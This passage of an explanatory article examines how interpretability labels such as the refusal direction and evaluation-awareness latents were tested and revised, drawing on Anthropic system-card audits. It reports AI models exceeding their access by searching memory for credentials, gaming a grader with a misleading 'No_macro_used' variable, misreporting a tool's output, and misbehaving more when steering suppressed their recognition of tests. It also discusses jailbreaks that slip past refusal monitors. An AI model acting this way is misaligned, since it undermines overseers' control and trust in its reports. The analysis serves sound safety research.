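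The two studies measured different things. Predicting the 500th word-piece better than the 50th draws on every way in which earlier text helps, including recurring names and phrases, where copying is useful. Answering "small" is a much narrower skill. Induction heads could matter a great deal by the first measure and rather little by the second, so part of the disagreement is about what "in-context learning" means.

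### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls this in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

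They computed this at several layers and positions and kept the candidate that worked best. Erasing it from the activations throughout the model largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because both interventions changed refusal and the result holds for many models.

This evidence leaves two other explanations open. The harmful requests used to define the direction were also the ones that models refuse, so $r$ could represent harmfulness, with refusal as a consequence. Refusal could also depend on several directions. If it needs two signals at once, like the AND gate, erasing either one will prevent it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged the first possibility, writing that they used "refusal direction" as a functional description and that the direction might represent harm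 or danger.

Experiments from 2025 addressed both. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of averages. They found several directions that control refusal, including some that act independently of each other, and cones in which any mixture of directions also controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by taking one direction from the end of the user's instruction and another from the end of the formatting that follows it. Steering with the first made models judge harmless instructions to be harmful, while steering with the second tended to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, weakened the refusal signal while the model still registered the request as harmful.

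So "refusal" is a fair label for the direction taken from the later position, but calling it "the" direction wrongly implied that no other direction mattered. A monitor that reads only this direction could miss a harmful request when a jailbreak has worked.

Labels for refusal may also depend on the text used to find them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work in which a refusal feature identified from chat-formatted data did not carry over to ordinary web text. That work used sparse autoencoders, so the failure could come from the autoencoders' training data rather than from the model.

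### What changed the names

All five revisions came from testing cases where the accepted name and a rival predicted different results, not from a failure to reproduce the original measurement. Donnelly and Roegiest found the predictive neuron again, and ROME edits also worked for Hase and colleagues. The later researchers examined the other 4,095 units, layers where the fact was supposedly not stored, text without names, heads of one kind but not the other, and harmfulness separately from refusal. These tests needed no new theory, and most would have been possible when the names were first proposed.

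Most of the localisation claims held up in some form, but the labels had to drop words such as "the", "main" or "knowledge". These cases can't show how often labels are wrong, because this section includes only labels that were revised. Estimating that rate would require a sample chosen without regard to outcome, including names that held up, such as the curve detectors in image models, and the far larger number that nobody has tested again.

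## Named features in audits of released models

Names such as "sentiment neuron" and "refusal direction" were used for a year or more before further experiments narrowed their meaning. A company that uses named features to assess a new model has to rely on the names much sooner, often before release. Anthropic publishes its assessments in system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and safety. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release, and later cards extend the method. Other developers may work differently.

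Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current task is a test. The output of recent Claude models sometimes mentions that the task may be a test, and the models rarely misbehave when it does. If a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, good test results may overstate how well it would behave in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore tries to detect evaluation awareness in the model's activations and to find out how the model behaves when steering suppresses it.

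### How the labels were assigned

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and compared each latent's average activation early in post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) with its average in the final model. Among the latents that increased most on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, several related to fake or fictional content. The audit focused on four latents: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

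The labels are based on the text that activates each latent and the tokens it promotes. A language model wrote most of them, but people wrote the labels for these four. The same top-ten lists also contain a latent for "word fragments and partial tokens" and one for JavaScript code, neither of which the researchers studied further. This selection is a reasonable way to look for leads, but it means the researchers chose the four partly because they fitted an existing suspicion.

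Treating the "fake or suspicious content" latent as a sign of evaluation awareness requires a further inference. The latent promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the test scenarios are full of suspicious content, such as an opportunity to delete audit files about improper payments. The latent could be responding to the wrongdoing in the story rather than to the fact that the story is invented. On the main set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused the increase, but the wrongdoing in the prompts could have.

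The wording of a label can affect whether a finding seems concerning. Anthropic labelled a latent in Claude Opus 4.5 "fraud/deception" because it was active on descriptions of scams, often ones in which somebody assumes a false identity. The latent was also active when a user asked the model to play a customer in a harmless training exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic found this somewhat concerning and could not rule out that the model regarded the roleplay as deceptive. But a label like "pretending to be somebody else" would cover both the scams and the exercise, and under that label the activity during the exercise would be no cause for concern. Testing the latent on frauds without a false identity, such as a doctored invoice, would help to decide between the two labels.

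Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a search for latents that starts from a concept, such as deception or distress. An automated pipeline writes pairs of texts that differ in that concept, and researchers look for latents that distinguish the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, reports using such latents to monitor training on a large scale. The system flagged a transcript if a latent's peak activation was in the top 1 per cent. Because a latent can also activate when the model is only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, a second pipeline discarded groups of such transcripts.

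An early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it had not been given, and a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active as it did so. In steering experiments, Anthropic found that turning this latent up made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse, although the label might lead one to expect more searching. Turning it down also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky act and a negative judgement of it.

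### Steering against suspicion

Anthropic tests whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour by subtracting directions associated with it from the model's activations. Some of these are the directions of latents, and others are contrastive directions, which are differences between activations on two prompts. For the "testing vs. conversation" direction, one prompt describes the assistant as an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the other describes it as having a conversation with a user.

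Anthropic tried ten latents and four contrastive directions on Sonnet 4.5. Without steering, the model voiced suspicion in more than 80 of 100 tempting scenarios and misbehaved in none. Subtracting any of the directions reduced the spoken suspicion. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions, typically in 5 per cent of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 or 9 per cent. Ten random latents, applied at the same strength, reduced spoken suspicion less and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that, at least for the latents, the strongest effects on behaviour don't come merely from disturbing the model. The random latents are a weaker control for the contrastive directions, because Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of those directions.

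The effect also depended on the scenario. In a test of research sabotage, steering caused one or a few misaligned actions in 50 trials, and in a test about financial crimes it caused none. On the first set of scenarios, even at its worst, the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time.

Later models gave different results.

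| Model | Directions subtracted | Control | Change in misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 latents, 4 contrastive | Random latents | From 0 to at most 8–9% in the main scenarios |
| Opus 4.5 | Several latents, 4 contrastive | Random latents | Slight, in a few settings |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 contrastive | Contrasts between neutral sentences | Moderate for one direction, in audits by another AI model |
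| Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 contrastive | Contrasts between neutral sentences | Moderate for all three, in similar audits |

Before training Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed material that it thought encouraged evaluation awareness, and it never trained the model on scenarios built to tempt it into serious misbehaviour. Steering still reduced the model's stated suspicion of being tested but hardly changed its behaviour, so Anthropic inferred that evaluation awareness has less effect on this model than on Sonnet 4.5. That may be right, but the directions and tests differed from those used for Sonnet 4.5, and the new directions may have missed whatever the model uses to recognise tests. Random latents produced similar but weaker effects in the automated audits, so part of the small increase in misbehaviour probably came from steering itself.

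In Opus 4.6, only the "testing vs. conversation" direction had much effect. Anthropic labelled two of the other three "evaluation awareness". If all four directions captured the same recognition of a test equally well, they should have had similar effects at similar strengths. Something specific to the "testing vs. conversation" prompts may therefore matter, such as the word "simulated" or the presence of a user.

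### What else the direction might carry

Anthropic itself raises the most obvious rival explanation, which is that a direction might combine evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave well. Let $e$ be a direction for recognising tests and $m$ a direction for ethical caution, perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and suppose that the direction found is $v = (e + m)/\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting it with strength $\alpha$ gives $h' = h - \alpha v$, so that

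$$h' \cdot e = h \cdot e - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h' \cdot m = h \cdot m - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The steered model's output expresses less suspicion because the model has less of $e$, and the model misbehaves more because it has less of $m$. This would happen even if recognising a test had no effect on behaviour. Steering with random latents can't reveal the problem, because they typically contain little of either direction.

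Anthropic considers this unlikely, since the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the activating text for the latents doesn't suggest ethics. But a model could have learned to associate testing with its best behaviour, and a prompt about testing would then activate both directions. The "fake or suspicious content" latent is also a doubtful example of a direction unrelated to ethics, since it promotes "fraud". In one transcript, the model with this latent suppressed used private data marked "DO NOT USE" while stating that this violated the policy, which is evidence against the idea that the suppression merely stopped it from noticing wrongdoing.

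Steered models may voice less suspicion for other reasons. Steering may make a model less inclined to comment on its situation, without changing whether it recognises the test. In a blackmail scenario, steering Opus 4.6 nearly eliminated voiced suspicion, but Anthropic still found signs of suspicion in the model's activations in a fairly large share of transcripts. Steering may also impair reasoning. When the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files, it didn't discuss the decision, whereas the unsteered model usually does when it misbehaves.

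Some directions are also broader than their use suggests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used one direction that contrasts monitored with unmonitored outputs, and another that contrasts agents who behave differently when observed with agents who don't. Monitoring also occurs in ordinary use, and the second contrast is designed to be partly about behaviour. Increased misbehaviour after subtracting either direction therefore doesn't show that the model had held back because it recognised a *test*.

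Even if a direction carried only evaluation awareness, suppressing it would not establish how the model behaves in real use. Anthropic points out that recognising a request as a possible test may be part of how a model detects attempts at misuse. If so, the same process would also occur during real attempts, and the steered model would look worse than the deployed one.

### Natural language autoencoders

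A sparse autoencoder needs somebody to label its latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a language model to describe an activation directly. The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and has to recover the activation. Training minimises

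$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the text allows no better guess than the average, and 1 means perfect recovery. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text does not convey 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

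The loss does not require the verbaliser's text to be true or even readable. The text is readable largely because both parts are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty for drifting too far from this starting point also helps. For the summaries, Claude was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point of each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser starts with one model's guesses about what goes on inside another, and later training may not remove them all.

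The two parts could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

The explanations still contain many false claims. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. True claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this was too noisy to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved, so a better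 reconstruction score is no evidence that the explanations have become more truthful.

Anyone can check a claim about the input against the input, but not a claim about what the model suspects or intends. Error rates for claims about the input don't carry over to claims about the model's suspicions or intentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes that recur across tokens, but if the verbaliser has learned to describe any contrived story as a test, that theme will recur too.

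Independent evidence can sometimes resolve the doubt. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message from an unhappy user in Russian. The verbaliser's explanations referred to Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", its only obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed without the verbaliser by finding examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response in the original language.

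The method also did better than sparse autoencoders in an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the verbaliser and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the motive. This is useful for an audit but makes it harder to tell whether a description came from the activation or from the verbaliser.

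### Measuring unspoken suspicion

To estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe the activations, and asked a language model whether any description showed evaluation awareness. One was enough for the whole transcript to count. They could not compare the results with the model's true beliefs, so they tested whether the measure moved as expected under three manipulations:

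- *Tests and real use.* Measured awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic it was 4 per cent.
- *Steering.* Adding a direction for being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- *Realistic wording.* Claude rewrote prompts to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

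The 5 per cent threshold is an approximate noise level based on the coding sessions. Two of the 50 sessions counted as aware, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent. Anthropic reports a rate below 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's website, compared with 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems.

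These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description has a chance $p$ of mentioning a test, and the descriptions are independent, a transcript counts as aware with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

A rate of one description in a thousand is enough to produce 4.9 per cent, and about six in a thousand would produce the 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. This calculation assumes that descriptions are independent, which they are not, but it shows why the figure can't be read as the model's confidence that it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate of *spoken* suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model voiced it. The suspicion was not detected even at tokens next to such a passage.

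The results of all three manipulations could also arise if the activations register only what kind of text the model is processing. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions of a task's format, yet one of the published examples of awareness is "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a benchmark's format without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. This would explain the results of the first and third manipulations, because real use contains fewer such formats and rewriting removes them. The second manipulation adds a direction built from prompts about testing, and the verbaliser then mentions testing. This shows that the verbaliser can read the direction, but not what produces it naturally. A better test would use real requests in a familiar benchmark format, such as a student pasting in an old benchmark question for homework.

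For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a second measure of evaluation awareness from the difference between activations on prompts that mention a test and prompts that don't. It was only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's readings. Both measures flagged the four examples in the card, so these are better supported than a typical case. In another task in the same card, the model used a macro even though macros were prohibited, and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbaliser's text described this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic did not test whether any such reasoning influenced what the model wrote. In the card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, not all of which the model put into words.

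### A tool that returned 492

During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes misreported its tools' output. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the result was 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Latents related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user.

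They first looked at when signs of deception appeared. The latents became active only after the model had given its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same timing in the verbaliser's explanations, which mentioned deception at the misreported number but not at the tokens before it. If the model had planned to deceive, we would expect earlier signs, although both methods could have missed them.

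An attribution graph then offered an explanation for 491 that does not require the model to have intended to deceive. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a latent for "ends in 91" was active on the question. A latent for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both latents influenced the final answer, but the first had more influence.

Anthropic therefore settled on the weaker interpretation that the model reported its own answer and only afterwards registered that this was misleading. Other evidence supports the second part of this interpretation. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The verbaliser's explanations are less reliable on the details. One described the assistant as attempting to give "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the correct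 answer to the problem and was wrong only as a report of the tool's output.

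## Ruling out rival explanations before giving a name

Anthropic could choose between two accounts of the answer 491 because they predicted different timing for the signs of deception. Researchers can look for the same kind of difference before they name a component or a latent:

1. List the explanations that fit the observations so far, including the dull ones.
2. Find inputs or interventions on which they predict different results.
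3. Decide beforehand which results would count against each explanation.
4. Run the same tests on matched controls, such as another latent that is active equally often.
5. Choose the weakest name that the results support.

The second step matters most, and Bayes' rule shows why. For two explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and an observation $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

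If a latent has a 95 per cent chance of being active on a passage under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it active doesn't change the odds between them, however many such passages a researcher reads. If the chance is 95 per cent under one explanation and 5 per cent under the other, a single active passage multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 19.

### An invented latent called "apology"

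Suppose a latent is most active on messages like "We're sorry for the delay" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a language model has labelled it "apology". (This example is invented.) At least four other explanations fit the same messages. The latent might respond to the word "sorry", the polite style of customer service, the opening words of a sentence, or an upcoming refusal.

The researchers write 100 passages for each of five tests. Each test isolates one property, and the researchers measure the latent's activity only at the relevant words. An explanation that predicts activity fails if the latent is active on fewer than 80 of the 100 passages, and one that predicts inactivity fails if the latent is active on more than 20.

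| Passages | "Apology" | "Sorry" | Service style | Sentence opening | Coming refusal | Active (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends apologise without "sorry", late in a sentence | yes | no | no | no | no | 93% |
| "Sorry" without an apology ("in a sorry state") | no | yes | no | no | no | 6% |
| Service style with nothing to apologise for | no | no | yes | no | no | 11% |
| Opening words of neutral sentences | no | no | no | yes | no | 3% |
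| Last word of a request that the model bluntly refuses | no | no | no | no | yes | 91% |

A control latent that is equally active on ordinary text stays below 5 per cent in every row, so the passages don't simply activate latents in general.

All five explanations fail. "Apology" wrongly predicted that the latent would be inactive before blunt refusals, and "coming refusal" wrongly predicted that it would be inactive on apologies between friends. The researchers now suspect that the latent responds either to apologies and refusals specifically or to any message that disappoints the reader. Bad news such as "Your train has been cancelled" can distinguish between these two explanations. Because the researchers thought of both after seeing the results, they write 100 new passages, and the latent is active on 89 of them.

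The names "letting the reader down" and "bad news" fit the latent equally well, because every passage that activated it was addressed to somebody. Newspaper reports of a dam failure could separate the two, since they contain bad news but don't let the reader down. Until someone runs that test, the most cautious name the evidence supports is "active on apologies, refusals and bad news".

The name also shouldn't imply that the latent makes the model apologise. When the researchers suppress it before polite refusals, the share that contain an apology falls from 88 to 85 per cent, but an equally large change to the control latent lowers the share to 84 per cent. So there is no evidence that this latent specifically affects apologies, and steering with it probably wouldn't make a model more contrite.

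### Curve detectors

Curve detectors are a good example of a name with several independent lines of evidence behind it. They are neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and each responds to curves in a particular orientation. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues presented the evidence in a series of articles that began in 2020:

- *Generated images.* When they optimised an image to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the result showed curves in the neuron's orientation.
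- *Photographs.* Real images that strongly activate the neuron contain such curves. The researchers also sorted photographs from the whole range of activations, not only the top.
- *Drawn curves.* The neuron responds to artificial curves, which come without the objects that have curves in photographs.
- *Rotation.* As a curve turns, one neuron's response fades and that of the neuron for the next orientation grows.
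- *Incoming weights.* The neuron's weights combine earlier detectors of lines and simpler curves in an arrangement that follows the curve.
- *Later use.* Neurons in later layers combine curve detectors to detect circles and other rounded shapes.
- *A handmade copy.* The researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they had proposed, and it behaved much like the trained one.

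These lines of evidence compensate for each other's weaknesses. Photographs alone could not rule out that the neuron detects wheels or faces, but the drawn curves contain neither. An image generated by optimisation might be an artefact of that process, but the photographs are not. The weights and the handmade copy instead address how the neuron computes its response. The researchers still allowed that something else might occasionally activate these neurons.

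Curves are an unusually easy case because a researcher can draw one and rotate it by ten degrees. Nobody knows how to vary deception in such a controlled way.

### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about several components implies many predictions, and devising a test for each by hand is slow. Causal scrubbing derives the tests from the hypothesis. For example, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers the claim that a unit detects whether the input is even. If that is all the unit does, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should leave the output unchanged.

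Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains it with a network that receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. A further part, C, and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. The test then works like this:

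1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps, and match each step to a part of the network.
2. Draw an input at random, such as (5, 2, 7), and keep its right answer, "yes".
3. Work backwards from the output. For each part with a proposed role, draw another input that gives the same value for its step, and use that input from there on. For A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
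4. Give the parts that supposedly don't matter their activations from an unrelated random input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture and score it against the original answer. Repeat this many times and average the loss.

The result is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

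Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned to other inputs. If the hypothesis had been that A detects odd numbers, it would have allowed the researchers to replace A's activation on 5 with its activation on 1. That swap can turn a "yes" into a "no", so the score would fall.

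Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two versions of the hypothesis recovered 88 and 84 per cent of the performance, but the more specific full version recovered only 72 per cent. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. In a two-layer language model, the simplest account of how induction heads work recovered 35 per cent on text where induction is likely to help. Several additions, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the figure to 86 per cent. The heads do continue repeated sequences, but the usual account of how they do it left out a good deal.

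The method also takes a lot of compute. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially and each path needs part of a run. A 12-layer transformer has 24 attention layers and MLP blocks in total, and information can pass through or bypass each one, so there are $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths.

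### What causal scrubbing can miss

Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, because both allow the same swaps. In the "Mary and John" sentences, the recipient is always the only name that occurs once, so "recipient" and "unrepeated name" would get identical scores. Lee and colleagues imagine a similar problem in a system that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. No analysis of that data can decide between them, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a woman who is a doctor could.

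A wrong hypothesis can even get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports false positives from what it calls cancellation, where the swaps improve the model's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others. For example, suppose the numbers in the three-number network are random digits from 0 to 9, and A actually checks whether the first is greater than 6. The network is then wrong whenever the first number is 4, 5 or 6 and the second is at most 3, which happens 12 per cent of the time ($0.3 \times 0.4$). Under the hypothesis, A still checks for numbers greater than 3, so the test exchanges A's activations freely among the digits 4 to 9. Only 7, 8 and 9 switch A on, so the scrubbed network is wrong on half of the cases where the first number is greater than 3 and the second is not, which is also 12 per cent of the time ($0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). The average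 loss is unchanged and the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent. Comparing the two networks input by input would expose the error, because only the scrubbed network is ever wrong when the first number is 8.

Leaving components out of a hypothesis can also raise its score. On sentences where copying a name is correct, heads that suppress copying only hurt performance. Testing a hypothesis that omits these heads scrambles their output, which improves performance and can hide the damage from another omission. Correlated errors can have a similar effect. If two components each add an error with variance 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the total variance is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$. Drawing the two activations from different inputs removes the covariance and lowers the total to 2, so a hypothesis that omits the correlation may seem more accurate.

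The available data also limit the test. A swap requires another input with exactly the same value, and there may be none if the hypothesis is about a first name at three particular positions in a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety (2024)* compares three formal tests and describes causal scrubbing as the most permissive and full causal abstraction as the strictest.

It's also unclear how high an explanation should score. Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing among the popular methods in 2026, and write that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. One of causal scrubbing's developers later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret such percentages. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95 per cent, but didn't know whether one that scored much lower was nearly right or practically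 useless.

### Stating assumptions and thresholds

Three papers from 2026 propose rules for how researchers should support a claim about a mechanism.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to disclose their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to establish a causal claim. They want each paper to state whether its claim is causal, explain how the evidence is supposed to establish it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They write that "Validation is not identification," meaning that a circuit can be faithful even though its explanation is wrong. Each method has its own assumptions, and results in earlier sections have already challenged some of them.

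| Method | An assumption it needs | A result that challenges it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch does not activate a dormant pathway | A direction in a nearly irrelevant MLP block changed GPT-2 small's output |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own features | Dictionaries trained from different starting values contain different latents |
| Causal abstraction | The search finds a real match and not an artefact | Flexible maps matched an algorithm to networks with random weights |
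| Probing with ablation | The information is in a few neurons | Classifiers without the sentiment neuron did about as well |

The proposal takes little effort to follow, and readers would know where to look for an error. Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect the practice is weaker. Two coders found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of 30 papers, but they saw only the titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they were very unlikely to find such a section in the main text. They also agreed in only 57 per cent of cases on how much a paper disclosed.

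In a smaller audit, one coder checked the main text of ten hand-picked papers. Six discussed some of their assumptions, but none had a section dedicated to them. The coding can be harsh. For example, it records no falsification test for Wang and colleagues, although their completeness test counted against their circuit.

McCann suggests fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. McCann wrote a complete description of a tiny transformer that checks brackets, with 104,448 parameters, and set it four tests:

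- The description's output probabilities must differ from the model's by less than 0.0001 on average, measured as KL divergence.
- Its weights must match the model's to within a mean squared error of 0.001.
- The effects it predicts for patching single components must correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
- The losses it predicts for ablating them must do the same.

Fixing a threshold in advance is useful only if the test could fail. The last three tests could not, because McCann had built the description from the model's own weights and predicted the effects with integrated gradients, which match the measured effects automatically. The description missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74 on the first test, the only one it could have failed. McCann is open about all this. When McCann applied the description to copies of the model trained from other random starting points, the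 correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This led to the paper's main finding, that such copies perform the same computation in rotated coordinates.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* draws its principles from neuroscience. One of them separates a component's causal relevance, meaning that it affects a behaviour, from its causal role. Hu and colleagues ask researchers who want to establish a role to state the operation they think the component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same.

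Hu and colleagues' best example concerns mice that have to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neurons on both sides of the brain are active during this time. Each side might sustain its own activity, the two might serve as backups for each other, or each might need the other all the time. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon after they stopped, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would have shown that it could recover, but not that it needed the other side to do so.

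Hu and colleagues also recommend treating the choice of component as a hypothesis. A researcher who studies one attention head may find the right operation but attribute it to the wrong unit, for example if several heads perform it together. The five explanations in the "apology" example don't address this possibility, because they all assume that a single latent is the right thing to name.

### Can AI agents design the experiments?

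If listing rival explanations and separating them takes people too long, language models could do some of the work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). They used 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs, so the right description of each component was available. An agent observed a component, proposed a role for it, then planned and ran an experiment to test that proposal.

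Two people rated the plans for 17 components from 0 to 2, giving a 2 only if the plan's intervention would separate the hypothesis from nearby alternatives. The lower of the two ratings for each plan averaged 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for the small open model Qwen-3-Coder. The raters often disagreed (a weighted kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

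One of the weaker plans shows what the raters were looking for. A transformer had to report what fraction of the letters so far were "x", so its final answer for "c, x, a" should be one third. The agent proposed that an attention head computes this fraction by attending mainly to the "x" positions. It planned to test this by replacing the head's output with its average output and checking whether the answers got worse. The answers should get worse if the agent is right, but they would also get worse if the head attended equally to all positions and averaged a signal that marks each "x", which is how the program actually works. Looking at the head's attention on "c, x, a" would distinguish the two explanations, because equal attention puts a third of the weight on each letter.

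Good plans didn't guarantee good explanations. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52 per cent of its code runs succeeded, and its descriptions of components scored lower than those of Claude and Gemini. Agents may also not intervene on the network unless told to. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing any steps, and it intervened in only 15.

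### The pragmatic objection

Researchers have good reason to use a name before doing all this, because a provisional name helps them decide what to test next. For example, the guess behind the label "Name Mover" suggested the copying test that later supported it.

Testing every name would also take a lot of time or money. At one hour per latent, a dictionary of 34 million latents would take about 17,000 working years. The commercial models in the study by Khan and colleagues cost roughly 20 to 90 cents per component. At that rate, the same dictionary would cost between 7 and 31 million dollars, and many of the resulting descriptions would still be wrong.

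Researchers also can never rule out every rival explanation, because they can't test one they haven't thought of. The correct explanation of the "apology" latent, for example, was missing from the original list. Redwood Research calls interpretability arguments "defeasible", meaning that a later argument can always overturn them.

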